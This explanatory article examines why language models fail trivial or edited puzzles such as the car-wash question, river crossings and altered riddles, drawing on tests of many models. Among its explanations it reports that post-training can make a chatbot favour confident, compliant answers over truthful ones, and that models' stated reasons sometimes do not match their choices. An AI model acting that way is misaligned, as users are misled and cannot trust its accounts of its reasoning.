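# Why language models fail simple puzzles, and what next-token prediction has to do with it

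## What next-token prediction is, and what counts as a brittle failure

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The best models now solve research-level mathematics problems, yet they can miss a question that a child answers, or give a sensible answer to one wording of a question and a silly answer to another. A common explanation is that developers first train the models to continue familiar text, so they answer a familiar question that resembles the prompt instead of the one asked. The plausibility of this explanation depends a good deal on what the training rewards.

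### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model therefore doesn't take in text letter by letter. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A decent model gives "deserved" or "expected" a high probability of coming next and "grapes" a very low one.

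To generate text, a program repeats the same calculation. It picks a token from the list, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. With sampling, the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

In training, the text already exists, so the true next token is there to compare with the model's estimate. The loss is a penalty for how little probability the model gave it:

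$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{true next token})$$

The loss is 0 if the model gave the true token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave one half, and 6.91 if it gave 0.001. These losses are in nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. A separate program, the optimizer, calculates how much each of the model's internal weights contributed to the loss and adjusts them slightly so that the true token would get a higher probability next time. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion such weights, according to Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers repeat this procedure over web pages, books, transcripts and whatever else they can gather.

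What training minimises is an average, and an average forgives rare mistakes. Suppose that a riddle appears 1,000 times in a body of text. In 999 copies it asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of bricks weighs more, and the answer is "neither". In one copy somebody has written "a ton of bricks", and the answer is "bricks". A predictor that takes account of the changed word can give the true answer a probability of 1 every time, for a loss of 0. A predictor that ignores the word can do no better than match the overall frequencies, 0.999 for "neither" and 0.001 for "bricks". Its average loss per occurrence is

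$$0.999 \times 0.0010 + 0.001 \times 6.91 \approx 0.0079 \text{ nats}$$

Reading the word would reduce the loss on this riddle by only that much. A predictor that cannot tell which of two equally common words comes next loses 0.69 nats each time, almost ninety times as much, so ordinary uncertainties like that one affect training far more. The adjustments to the weights also cancel out. With the probabilities at 0.999 and 0.001, the edited copy pushes the predictor strongly away from "neither", while each of the 999 usual copies pushes it towards "neither" about a thousandth as strongly. Training can reduce the loss further only by changing weights that respond to the difference between "pound" and "ton". Yet a tester who gives this predictor the edited riddle gets the wrong answer 999 times in 1,000.

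These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody counted the riddles. A real model also does not learn each riddle in isolation, and it may apply what it learns from the many other sentences where the difference between "pound" and "ton" matters. Even on the riddles, the loss is always slightly lower if the model takes the word into account than if it ignores it.

Researchers disagree about whether good prediction requires understanding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network which learns to predict text accurately is "learning a world model". The neural-network researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Mitchell cites both positions in The Yale Review, along with Sutskever's remark in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than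 people". The same arithmetic makes Sutskever's two remarks compatible, because a model can learn a lot about the world where that knowledge often lowers the loss and still learn little about wordings that rarely occur.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, used the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid of sliding tiles that the player has to put in order, as a case small enough to check. Bhatia made up a language with 17 tokens, one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop to mark the end. A sentence in this language lists the 16 squares of a starting board and then the moves that solve it. Bhatia trained a small model, with the same kind of architecture as ChatGPT, on a million such sentences, which a solving program had written for random boards. The model failed on two of 3,000 new boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move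 away from solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board already in order, where the only right output was the full stop. The model had given each of its initial missteps a probability above 97 percent.

The training data account for this well. Only about one random board in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would contain, on average, a third of one such board. Every training sentence passes through nearly solved positions just before it ends, but the training data almost certainly included no sentence that began with one. Because Bhatia controlled all of the training text, unfamiliarity is a convincing explanation here. It is much less clear how far the result applies to a commercial assistant, which is trained on vast, mixed text and by methods that go beyond imitation.

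### What later training adds

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding researcher of OpenAI, lists the training stages in the order laboratories added them. Supervised finetuning follows pretraining and trains the model on examples of the conversations its developers want. The text is new, but the task is still to predict the next token. The next stage uses human feedback. Workers compare several replies to one prompt and choose the best, and developers use those choices to train the model to produce the kind of reply workers prefer. The training signal in this stage applies to a whole reply instead of a single token.

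In 2025, laboratories added a much longer stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model writes its own attempts and is rewarded for correct ones, so it has no fixed text to imitate. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's account, in which models learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and go back and forth until something works, in a way that looks to people like reasoning. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

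A reasoning model has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and "thinking mode" is this behaviour switched on. Raschka writes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that almost every major developer released a reasoning model after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and that pretraining is still the required foundation for everything else. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens allows more computation, and later tokens can build on a premise already written down. That premise may be wrong, however. If the first line of thinking restates an edited riddle as the famous version, the remaining steps may carefully solve the famous version instead of the one the user asked about.

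"Autocomplete" only partly describes today's assistants. They still produce every reply token by token from a list of probabilities, but those probabilities no longer estimate what would come next in a document from the internet. Post-training has shifted them towards what human raters preferred and what automatic checkers marked correct. Anyone who blames next-token prediction for a failure in 2026 therefore needs evidence that tendencies learned in pretraining survive the later stages.

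### Brittle failures and jagged intelligence

A brittle failure is a wrong answer to an easy question from a model that correctly answers a harder or closely similar one. If a model gets all long division wrong, it is bad at long division, but its failures aren't brittle. A model can fail in two ways when someone edits a question. It can change its answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, or it can keep its answer when a fact that determines the correct answer changes. The second kind of failure looks more like a reply to a different, better-known question.

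"Jagged intelligence" is a wider term for an uneven profile of ability across many tasks. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced it to a social-media post by Karpathy on 25 July 2024. Karpathy used it to describe how leading models solve complex mathematics problems but struggle with some very dumb ones. His example was a model that answered wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, a management scholar, replied by pointing to a 2023 paper he had co-authored. That paper used "jagged technological frontier" for the line between tasks that AI does easily and seemingly similar ones that it cannot do. Karpathy said he might have come across it.

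Some of the surprise comes from judging models by what we expect of people. In remarks quoted by The Indian Express, Karpathy wrote that a person's knowledge and problem-solving ability are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in current systems. A question that is easy for people may therefore be hard for a model, and a silly mistake does not show that the model's impressive results elsewhere are fake.

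Recent models solve some very hard problems and fail some easy ones. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the research-level part of a mathematics test. Two months later, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Humanity's First Exam* that models from several companies fail to count the four coffee mugs without steam in the foreground of a picture. The two results may come from different models. Visual perception also accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in that exam, and resemblance to familiar text does not obviously explain why a model would miscount mugs.

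The exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote, is more useful for showing how little a single screenshot proves. It consists of 544 prompts, grouped in families of four closely related variants, and the team ran them repeatedly on 18 models. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single attempt. On a stricter score, which requires a correct answer on every repeated attempt and every variant in a family, they averaged 85.8 percent. A user who tries such a question once will usually see a correct answer, and may conclude that a failure another user really saw was invented. The percentages do not describe easy questions in general, because the team kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure on it would look absurd.

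### What the evidence has to settle

Discussions of these failures often mix three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. The most modest is that the failures are real and repeatable, meaning they recur when other people ask named models the same question many times. A stronger claim is that closeness to familiar text causes them. Wrong answers that fit the famous version of a puzzle suggest this, but a better test is to vary how familiar the wording is while keeping the difficulty the same, and see whether the errors change with it. The strongest claim is that the same cause makes models easy to steer into nonsense, so that a person can choose which mistake a model makes by choosing the wording. This could be false even if familiarity explains the failures on puzzles, because a model might accept a user's false premise for a different reason, such as later training that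 favoured going along with users.

In effect, the causal claim is that models rely on surface cues, which are features of the wording that usually accompany a certain answer but don't determine it in the case at hand. Mitchell recounts in The Yale Review a 2018 finding about a neural network that classified pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions. This network didn't predict tokens, so a similar shortcut in a language model is only weak evidence that next-token prediction in particular is the cause.

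One of four rival explanations is that tokens hide the letters. A model that receives a word as one or two units doesn't get its spelling directly, so it may miscount the letters even when the question is familiar. This may well explain spelling errors, but it is unlikely to explain an error about "ton", which is a whole word that changes the meaning of the riddle.

Another possible explanation is that the model does too little computation before it answers. If so, thinking mode should remove most of the errors, and errors should become more common as problems take more steps. This explanation fits poorly with failures on puzzles edited to be trivial, because those puzzles take fewer steps than the originals.

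The question itself may also be at fault. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash has not said that the car needs to be there, and a reader may take odd wording for a mistake and answer the question the writer presumably meant. To check whether the question is at fault, a tester needs people's answers to it and a second version that states the missing condition.

The last rival explanation is that the model picked up a habit in post-training. ChatGPT's training can lead it to put confident and compliant answers above truthful ones, according to SlashGear's *4 Simple Questions ChatGPT Still Can't Answer*. This consumer-technology article gives no experimental evidence for the claim, but the mechanism is plausible. If raters prefer direct, fluent replies, a model learns to answer questions it might otherwise have challenged. The cleanest test is to give the same question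 to a pretrained model and to the assistant built from it. If the pretrained model already makes the mistake, post-training did not create it, though it may have failed to remove it.

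## Failures reported by users, and attempts to repeat them

Most of the famous brittle failures became known through screenshots that users posted. In the summer of 2024, people shared replies in which ChatGPT and other chatbots counted two r's in "strawberry", which has three. OpenAI evidently noticed, because when it presented o1, its first reasoning model, that September, it included a worked example with a coded message that deciphers to "There are three r's in strawberry". The usual explanation for this failure is that models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters.

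The question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, which Karpathy used as an example of jagged intelligence, spread in July 2024. Answering 9.11 is slightly easier to excuse than miscounting the r's, because version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9. But few people would read "bigger" that way unless someone had mentioned a program.

In the best-known case of 2026, a user writes that he wants to wash his car and that the car wash is 50 metres away, then asks, "Should I walk or drive?" He should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Kévin, who posts on Mastodon as @knowmadd, put the question to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dates his post to 15 February 2026. The post soon reached the programmers' forum Hacker News,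 where Jo counted 943 comments.

Accounts differ on where the question came from. The Indian Express reports that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they also told him to walk. The newspaper dates this only to "a few months" after the International Math Olympiad of summer 2025, which could be before or after the Mastodon post, and it doesn't call Weeraman the first. @knowmadd's post is therefore the earliest version with a firm date, and Jo and Li's team both credit him. Both versions use a distance of 50 metres, so one may derive from the other, but this doesn't show which came first. The wording may also matter. If Weeraman's prompt really included "take my car", it stated that the car had to go, which the car-wash question leaves unsaid.

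### Opper's test of 53 models

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) describes how Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single gateway, ran the question on 53 of them. Opper sent each model the same words with no system prompt, the instructions that a company usually places before a user's question. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a reasoning field. Opper left all other settings at the provider's defaults.

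Opper first called each model once. Eleven answered "drive" and 42 answered "walk". Opper then called each model ten more times, 530 calls in all, with no memory carried over between calls.

| "Drive" answers in ten runs | Number of models | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning, GPT-5 |
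| 4 to 6 | 5 | GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 Flash, Sonar Pro |
| 1 or 2 | 7 | including DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
| 0 | 33 | including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model |

The models did about as well when the questions were repeated as they had the first time. They got 11 of the 53 first answers right, or 21 percent, and 106 of the 530 later ones, or 20 percent. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse on repetition, but the number of passes fell from 11 to 5 because a pass now required ten correct answers out of ten instead of one out of one.

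Individual models' results varied considerably between the single call and the ten repeat runs. GLM-4.7 was wrong on the single call and then right six times in ten, while Kimi K2.5 was right on the single call and then right only five times in ten. Even ten runs are too few to rank models precisely. A model that answers "drive" 80 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance of getting all ten right, and one that answers "drive" 10 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance of getting none right. But luck cannot explain why the 33 models in the bottom row answered "walk" in all 330 of their runs, so the failure was real, and it was common in early 2026.

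The percentage of models that fail depends on which models are tested. Opper's 53 entries include twelve models from OpenAI and nine from Anthropic, several of them old, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and "Gemini 2.5 Pro EU" listed separately. Whichever models are included, the percentage doesn't show how often a typical user would encounter the failure.

Opper produced these data itself and has a commercial interest in them. Wunderlich ends by recommending that developers give models more context, which Opper's product does. But Opper published the full results, so others can check its count. The prompt is also public, so they can repeat the test, although providers may have changed or withdrawn the models since then.

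IBM scientist Chris Hay proposed two explanations in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. He said that language models predict the next token and can make such mistakes if they haven't seen this kind of question before. He also said the models that fail are typically small or have thinking switched off. Opper's results support the second explanation only in part. Grok-4-1 answered "drive" eight times in ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking gave that answer only twice in ten runs and Sonar Reasoning Pro never did, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older, lightweight model, gave it all ten times.

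Opper's test cannot show whether next-token prediction is the cause, because Opper gave every model the same question in the same words and never varied how familiar the wording was. Wunderlich's explanation is that the models have learned "short distance = walk" as a rule of thumb. This is plausible, but Opper didn't vary the distance either, and only later controlled studies did.

Most of the wrong answers mention the short distance, the fuel saved and the environment, which fits Wunderlich's view, but these written reasons may not explain the models' choices. On the single call, Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories, that food takes energy to produce, and that walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. On the ten later calls it gave the same argument but chose "walk" every time, so the argument did not determine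 its choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go into an automatic wash, but still chose "walk".

A correct answer can also be misleading. Li and colleagues point out that a model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it favours driving whenever it is given the choice. One way to tell these apart is to ask about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, where walking is fine. Opper didn't ask such a question, so even its five perfect scores don't show that those models took the car into account.

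### What a screenshot leaves out

One authentic screenshot shows that a model can fail, but it is little evidence of how often. Suppose that a chatbot gets a question wrong once in a thousand tries and a million people try it. They will produce about a thousand genuine screenshots of the mistake, and the 999,000 people who saw a correct answer have little reason to post it. Some people also look for failures on purpose, and they too have little reason to post correct answers. IBM describes Phil Nguyen, who makes comic videos in which he tries to frustrate chatbots. In one he says that a friend gave him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asks how to drink from it. The cup is upside down, but ChatGPT called it a "gag gift or novelty cup" and still insisted that it was unusable after he showed it a photo.

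The Mastodon post is better evidence than most, because assistants from four companies made the same mistake at once. But we don't know how many other questions the poster had tried first.

A screenshot also omits much of what the model received. The company that runs a chatbot usually adds a system prompt that users cannot see, and the chatbot may also draw on earlier conversations or search the web. According to IBM, ChatGPT offers "auto", "instant" and longer-thinking settings, and a screenshot may not show which one was on. Jo discovered the effect of hidden instructions by accident, when InterviewMate, a coaching program for job interviews, answered "drive" in a routine test while every model that Jo tried on its own answered "walk". Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 of Jo's trials with no system prompt and passed all 20 with one that imitated all the layers of InterviewMate's.

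More instructions do not always help, though. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that used a short instruction to reason in fixed steps. With that instruction alone, the model answered "drive" in all 20 trials. With the same instruction inside two longer system prompts, it did so in six of 20 trials for one prompt and in none for the other. Two users can therefore put the same question to what they think is the same model and accurately report opposite answers. Opper used no system prompt, which makes its comparison between models fairer but also means that it did not test the apps in the screenshots.

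Publishing a failure can also make it harder to repeat, because a famous question can end up in the next model's training data. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said that people could no longer reproduce the car-wash or cup failures at home because the examples were on Reddit: "It's been learned." IBM gives no test of this claim, and it was wrong for many models. Opper later built a service that puts a user's question to a panel of models. In one undated poll on it, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes were for walking. In another Opper poll of the same question, only 15 of 29 were for driving, the correct answer. The second panel included GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024. A model that old cannot have learned a question that appeared after its training ended, so its failure doesn't show whether newer models have learned it.

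A model that can search the web doesn't need to have learned the question. In a further session that Opper published, Sonar Pro correctly recommended taking the car and cited accounts of the "AI car wash test", including the mistake that other models make. In Opper's original test it had answered "drive" only four times in ten, and it based those answers on calculations about calories and emissions. Some users also reported that the big chatbots suddenly began to answer the exact English wording correctly. A company could achieve that by adding a line to a system prompt, but outsiders can't distinguish such a change from chance. A right answer to a famous question is therefore weak evidence that the model could answer a new question of the same kind, although a wrong answer is still a failure.

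### Whether the question is at fault

Some people on social media blamed the question. IBM quotes one comment calling it a "stupid and unclear example". A serious version of this complaint comes from the study of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and suitably informative. The linguistics paper *Hey, guess what* (2026) explains that when a remark seems redundant, listeners look for a reason it was worth making.

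Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash implies that either would work. If the car is at home and needs a wash, only driving would, so there is little reason to ask. A cooperative listener may therefore look for a situation in which the question makes sense. The car may already be at the car wash, or the owner may want to buy cleaning supplies there and wash it in his driveway. In either case, "walk" is good advice. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory holds that listeners accept the first accessible interpretation that meets their expectations of relevance. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) notes that when speaker and listener assume different things, the listener can arrive at the wrong meaning even if neither reasons carelessly.

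Opper used Rapidata, a company that gathers human feedback online, to give 10,000 people the same question and the same two options, with no further context. 71.5 percent chose "drive". By Wunderlich's own figure, then, roughly 2,850 people chose "walk", which refutes the claim at the start of his article that any human instinctively knows the answer.

With a sample that large, chance could shift the percentage by only about one point. A bigger worry is how carefully people answered, because they had two buttons and, in Wunderlich's words, "no time to think". But random clicking is unlikely to account for all the "walk" answers. That would require 57 percent of the sample to have clicked at random and everyone else to have chosen "drive". Some people probably did find the question odd and reinterpret it, and others probably noticed the short distance and answered too fast. Opper doesn't report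 their reasons, so the size of each group is unknown.

Wunderlich also concludes that GPT-5, with seven correct answers in ten, was about as reliable as the average human. But the two figures measure different things, because GPT-5 gave different answers to the same question on different runs, whereas each person answered only once. A person who chose "drive" might well choose it ten times out of ten.

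The human figure therefore partly supports the objection. The question is less clear than the jokes about it suggest, and a single "walk" doesn't prove that a model has a defect people lack. But most people still chose "drive", and 33 of the 53 models never did. The models' reasons also don't seem to follow from one charitable interpretation of the question. One answer in Opper's raw results recommends walking because the user would otherwise have to find parking at the car wash, and then tells the user to walk there and "drive your newly cleaned car home". The parking remark treats the car only as transport, while the user could drive it home only if it were already at the car wash or somehow got there by itself.

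The missing location does not seem to be the whole problem, because stating it did not always remove the error. One user reported that GPT-5.2 switched from "walk" to "drive" when the question added that the car was at home, though this is another case report. In one of Jo's conditions, the system prompt stated that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "drive" in six of 20 trials, up from none, but still recommended walking in most of the others.

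## Famous puzzles edited until they are trivial

The car-wash question has no famous original, so nobody can tell which familiar text, if any, led the models to answer "walk". Testers can avoid this problem by taking a puzzle that appears all over the internet and changing a number or a few words so that the answer should be obvious to a person. A model that relies on the new version's resemblance to the original will still give the old answer or work through the old solution, so testers know in advance what mistake to look for.

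### The river crossing and the chameleons

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, includes an edited version of a river-crossing puzzle. In the original, four people have 20 kg of supplies and a boat that carries 100 kg, and the task is to find the smallest number of crossings that gets everyone and everything across. Alex weighs 90 kg, Brook 80, Chris 60 and Dusty 40. Only Chris and Dusty are light enough to share the boat, so they have to keep bringing it back for the others, and the group needs nine crossings. In the edited version the boat carries 300 kg. The people and supplies weigh 290 kg together, so they need only one crossing.

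Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights correctly and noted that 290 kg was within the limit. It then wrote that the group still couldn't go all at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg", and proposed five crossings. In its plan, Alex and Brook cross together at 170 kg, far too much for the original boat, so the model was evidently using the new limit. But it kept the ferrying back and forth from the original puzzle. It justified the plan by claiming that, with Alex and Brook on board, the remaining 130 kg of capacity was not enough for Chris, Dusty and the supplies, which together weigh 120 kg.

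The original chameleon puzzle is hard. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting removes one chameleon from two of the colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. If only one colour is left, the other two both have zero chameleons, so the difference between them is zero. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and adding or subtracting threes never turns any of these into zero, so the chameleons can't all end up the same colour.

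Malek's team changed 13 to 15, so there are now as many purple chameleons as yellow ones. If each purple one meets a yellow one, all 47 end up maroon. Gemini 1.5 Pro used remainders after division by three, as in the usual solution to the original, and answered no. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the remainders too. It showed that they don't rule out an all-maroon island and never mentioned the simple pairing that produces one. Someone marking only the final answer wouldn't notice how closely o1 had followed the old solution.

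### Ninety-seven puzzles and their edited versions

The full set contains 97 puzzles, each with a human-written trivialised version, and four people marked the answers by hand. All ten models did worse on the trivialised versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8 to 62.9 percent, OpenAI's o3 from 87.6 to 74.2 percent, and GPT-4o from 75.3 to 19.6 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest drop, 61.9 points, and o3 the smallest, 13.4. The paper's text gives these drops as 54 and 9.1 points, which doesn't match its table.

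The drops probably overstate how often these models would miss a randomly chosen simplified puzzle. The people who wrote the edits had instructions to check that large models still used the original solution or gave the original answer, and to try another edit if the models did neither. An edit that fooled no model was therefore unlikely to enter the set.

For eight models, Malek and colleagues also counted the replies that carried over assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. Their counts imply that 73 to 91 percent of each model's wrong answers did this. For o1, it was 32 of 39 wrong answers, and 22 of those gave more or less the complete solution to the original. The writers chose their edits in a way that favoured this kind of mistake, so the percentages may be inflated too, but most of these errors were clearly not random slips.

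In a well-known question from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Linda is an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. The question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The answer is a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In the edited version, the description includes the fact that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. o1 identified this as the "Linda problem", explained the classic solution at length and chose the bank teller. For an edited riddle about five ducks standing around a chicken, it gave the original riddle's answer of three ducks and explained that "Chicken" was the nickname of one of them.

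Some answers that the team marked wrong are less clearly wrong. One edited puzzle describes a man in the dark with blue, black and red socks and asks how many he must take out "to have one sock for each foot". The official answer is two. o1 answered four, the number that guarantees a matching pair, and Malek's team treated this as a solution copied from another sock puzzle. But most people want their socks to match, so four is a sensible answer. Questions like this would lower the scores on the edited puzzles even if the models had not memorized any puzzles.

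### The same trivial problem in new words

A model might fail a trivialised puzzle because its wording resembles the original's, or because the model can't solve even the simple problem. To tell these apart, Malek's team took 64 trivialised puzzles with short answers and had models rewrite them in a different setting with the same logic. In one puzzle, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. Everyone can end up supporting Chelsea, because the Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off and switch.

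| Model | Original puzzle (% correct) | Trivialised (% correct) | Trivialised and reworded (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |

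Every model did better on the reworded versions than on the trivialised ones, by 5 to 19 points. The logic is the same in both, so a model that couldn't do the reasoning should fail both equally often. The main difference is that the trivialised version is written almost entirely in the words of a puzzle that probably appeared many times in the model's training data. The comparison therefore comes close to testing whether familiarity with the original puzzle causes the failures.

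The way the questions were selected weakens this evidence somewhat. The researchers looked for edited puzzles that models failed, and kept a rewording only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Both steps widen the gap between scores on the edited puzzles and scores on their rewordings. GPT-4o gained the most even though it wrote none of the rewordings, but a rewording that is easy for the model that wrote it is probably easier for other models too. Rewording the original puzzles as well would have been a useful check. If remembering the wording helps models solve the originals, their scores should fall when the wording changes, and selecting easy rewordings couldn't explain that fall.

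Rewording also recovered only part of what most models had lost. GPT-4o lost 25 points when the puzzles became trivial and regained 19, while o1 lost 27 and regained nine. Some reworded puzzles may still resemble the originals, since a reader who knows the chameleon puzzle could easily recognise it in the version about football fans. Other questions, like the one about the socks, may be ambiguous in any setting.

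On these 64 puzzles, o3 scored 75 percent on the trivialised versions and 73 percent on the originals. The difference is about one puzzle, so o3 showed essentially no drop here. This doesn't contradict the drop on the full set, because the two sets of scores can't come from the same marked answers. A score of 73 percent means o3 missed about 17 of the 64 originals, but it missed only 12 of all 97 when people marked them. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one table than between the two.

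Thinking before answering did not reliably help. On the full set, the four reasoning models (o1, o3, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored between 59.8 and 74.2 percent on the trivialised puzzles, and no other model scored above 48.5 percent. But these models differ from the others in more than their reasoning, so Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking variant make a closer comparison. They did about equally well on the originals, but the Thinking variant scored 17 points lower on the trivialised versions and 22 points lower on the reworded ones. This fits poorly with the idea that models fail only because they compute too little before answering.

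### Riddles with the trick removed

Malek's team called the trivialised puzzles obvious but didn't report how people did on them. In *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues at Princeton University gave edited riddles to both models and people. They collected 30 trick riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer became correct. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is one night after Sunday.

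Nine models each answered all 60 riddles ten times, for a total of 5,400 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them all, and its marks closely matched those of a person who independently marked 240 of them. The 100 adults each wrote answers to three real riddles and three edited ones in a quiet room, with no time limit.

The models answered 84.9 percent of the real riddles correctly, but 50.7 percent of the edited ones. People answered 50.5 percent of the real riddles correctly and 80.5 percent of the edited ones. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8 percent of their wrong answers to edited riddles, while people looked for one on 11.6 percent of all the edited riddles.

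In these scores, any answer that makes logical sense counts as correct. The team had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, but noticed that others sometimes worked. For example, the cowboy who leaves on Monday could still have a horse called Sunday. Under the planned scoring, people still did better on the edited riddles, getting 77.4 percent right compared with 36.7 percent of the real ones, and all nine models still did worse on the edited riddles.

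The average includes two models with very different results. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7 percent on the real riddles to 34.6 percent on the edited ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0 to 86.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the five models that answered the car-wash question correctly in all ten of Opper's repeat runs, so avoiding one kind of brittle failure does not guarantee avoiding another. Gemini's score is higher than the human average, which suggests a model trained to predict text can learn to avoid this mistake.

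The study's main limit is that Fascendini and colleagues did not use thinking mode. They also asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, which left the models little room to work anything out. The results therefore describe quick answers, and thinking might have changed them considerably. The team reports that none of the nine models was thinking, but it switched thinking off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models' settings at their defaults. If Gemini 3.1 Pro did some reasoning by default, that could help explain its unusually good score.

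### Better memory, more mistakes

If models fail edited riddles because they remember the originals, they should fail more often on edited versions of the riddles they remember well. To measure how well models remember the originals, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of the words of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost exactly, but there were other riddles that none of them could complete this closely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly.

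When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the real riddle were 43 percent higher and its odds of solving the edited version were 24 percent lower. That 24 percent drop in odds would lower a 50 percent chance of being right to about 43 percent. The analysis accounted for differences in model ability and riddle difficulty, so a few weak models or confusing riddles probably don't explain the result.

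This is stronger evidence for the familiarity explanation than the overall drop, because general difficulty with riddles can't easily explain why remembering one would make its edited version harder. But remembering a riddle doesn't make the mistake inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the same number of riddles, yet Gemini solved more than twice as many of the edited ones. Something else must affect whether a model gives the remembered answer when it no longer fits. The test also can't show whether a model learned a riddle in pretraining or post-training, because the team tested only finished assistants. Pretraining is the obvious place, but post-training may have included famous puzzles too.

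### Variants that change the answer

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University used fewer puzzles but more variants of each. They started with 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 variants with different correct answers. Three people marked the replies. OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3 and GPT-4o 29.5. These scores cover only the variants, so they don't measure a drop from the originals as Malek's do.

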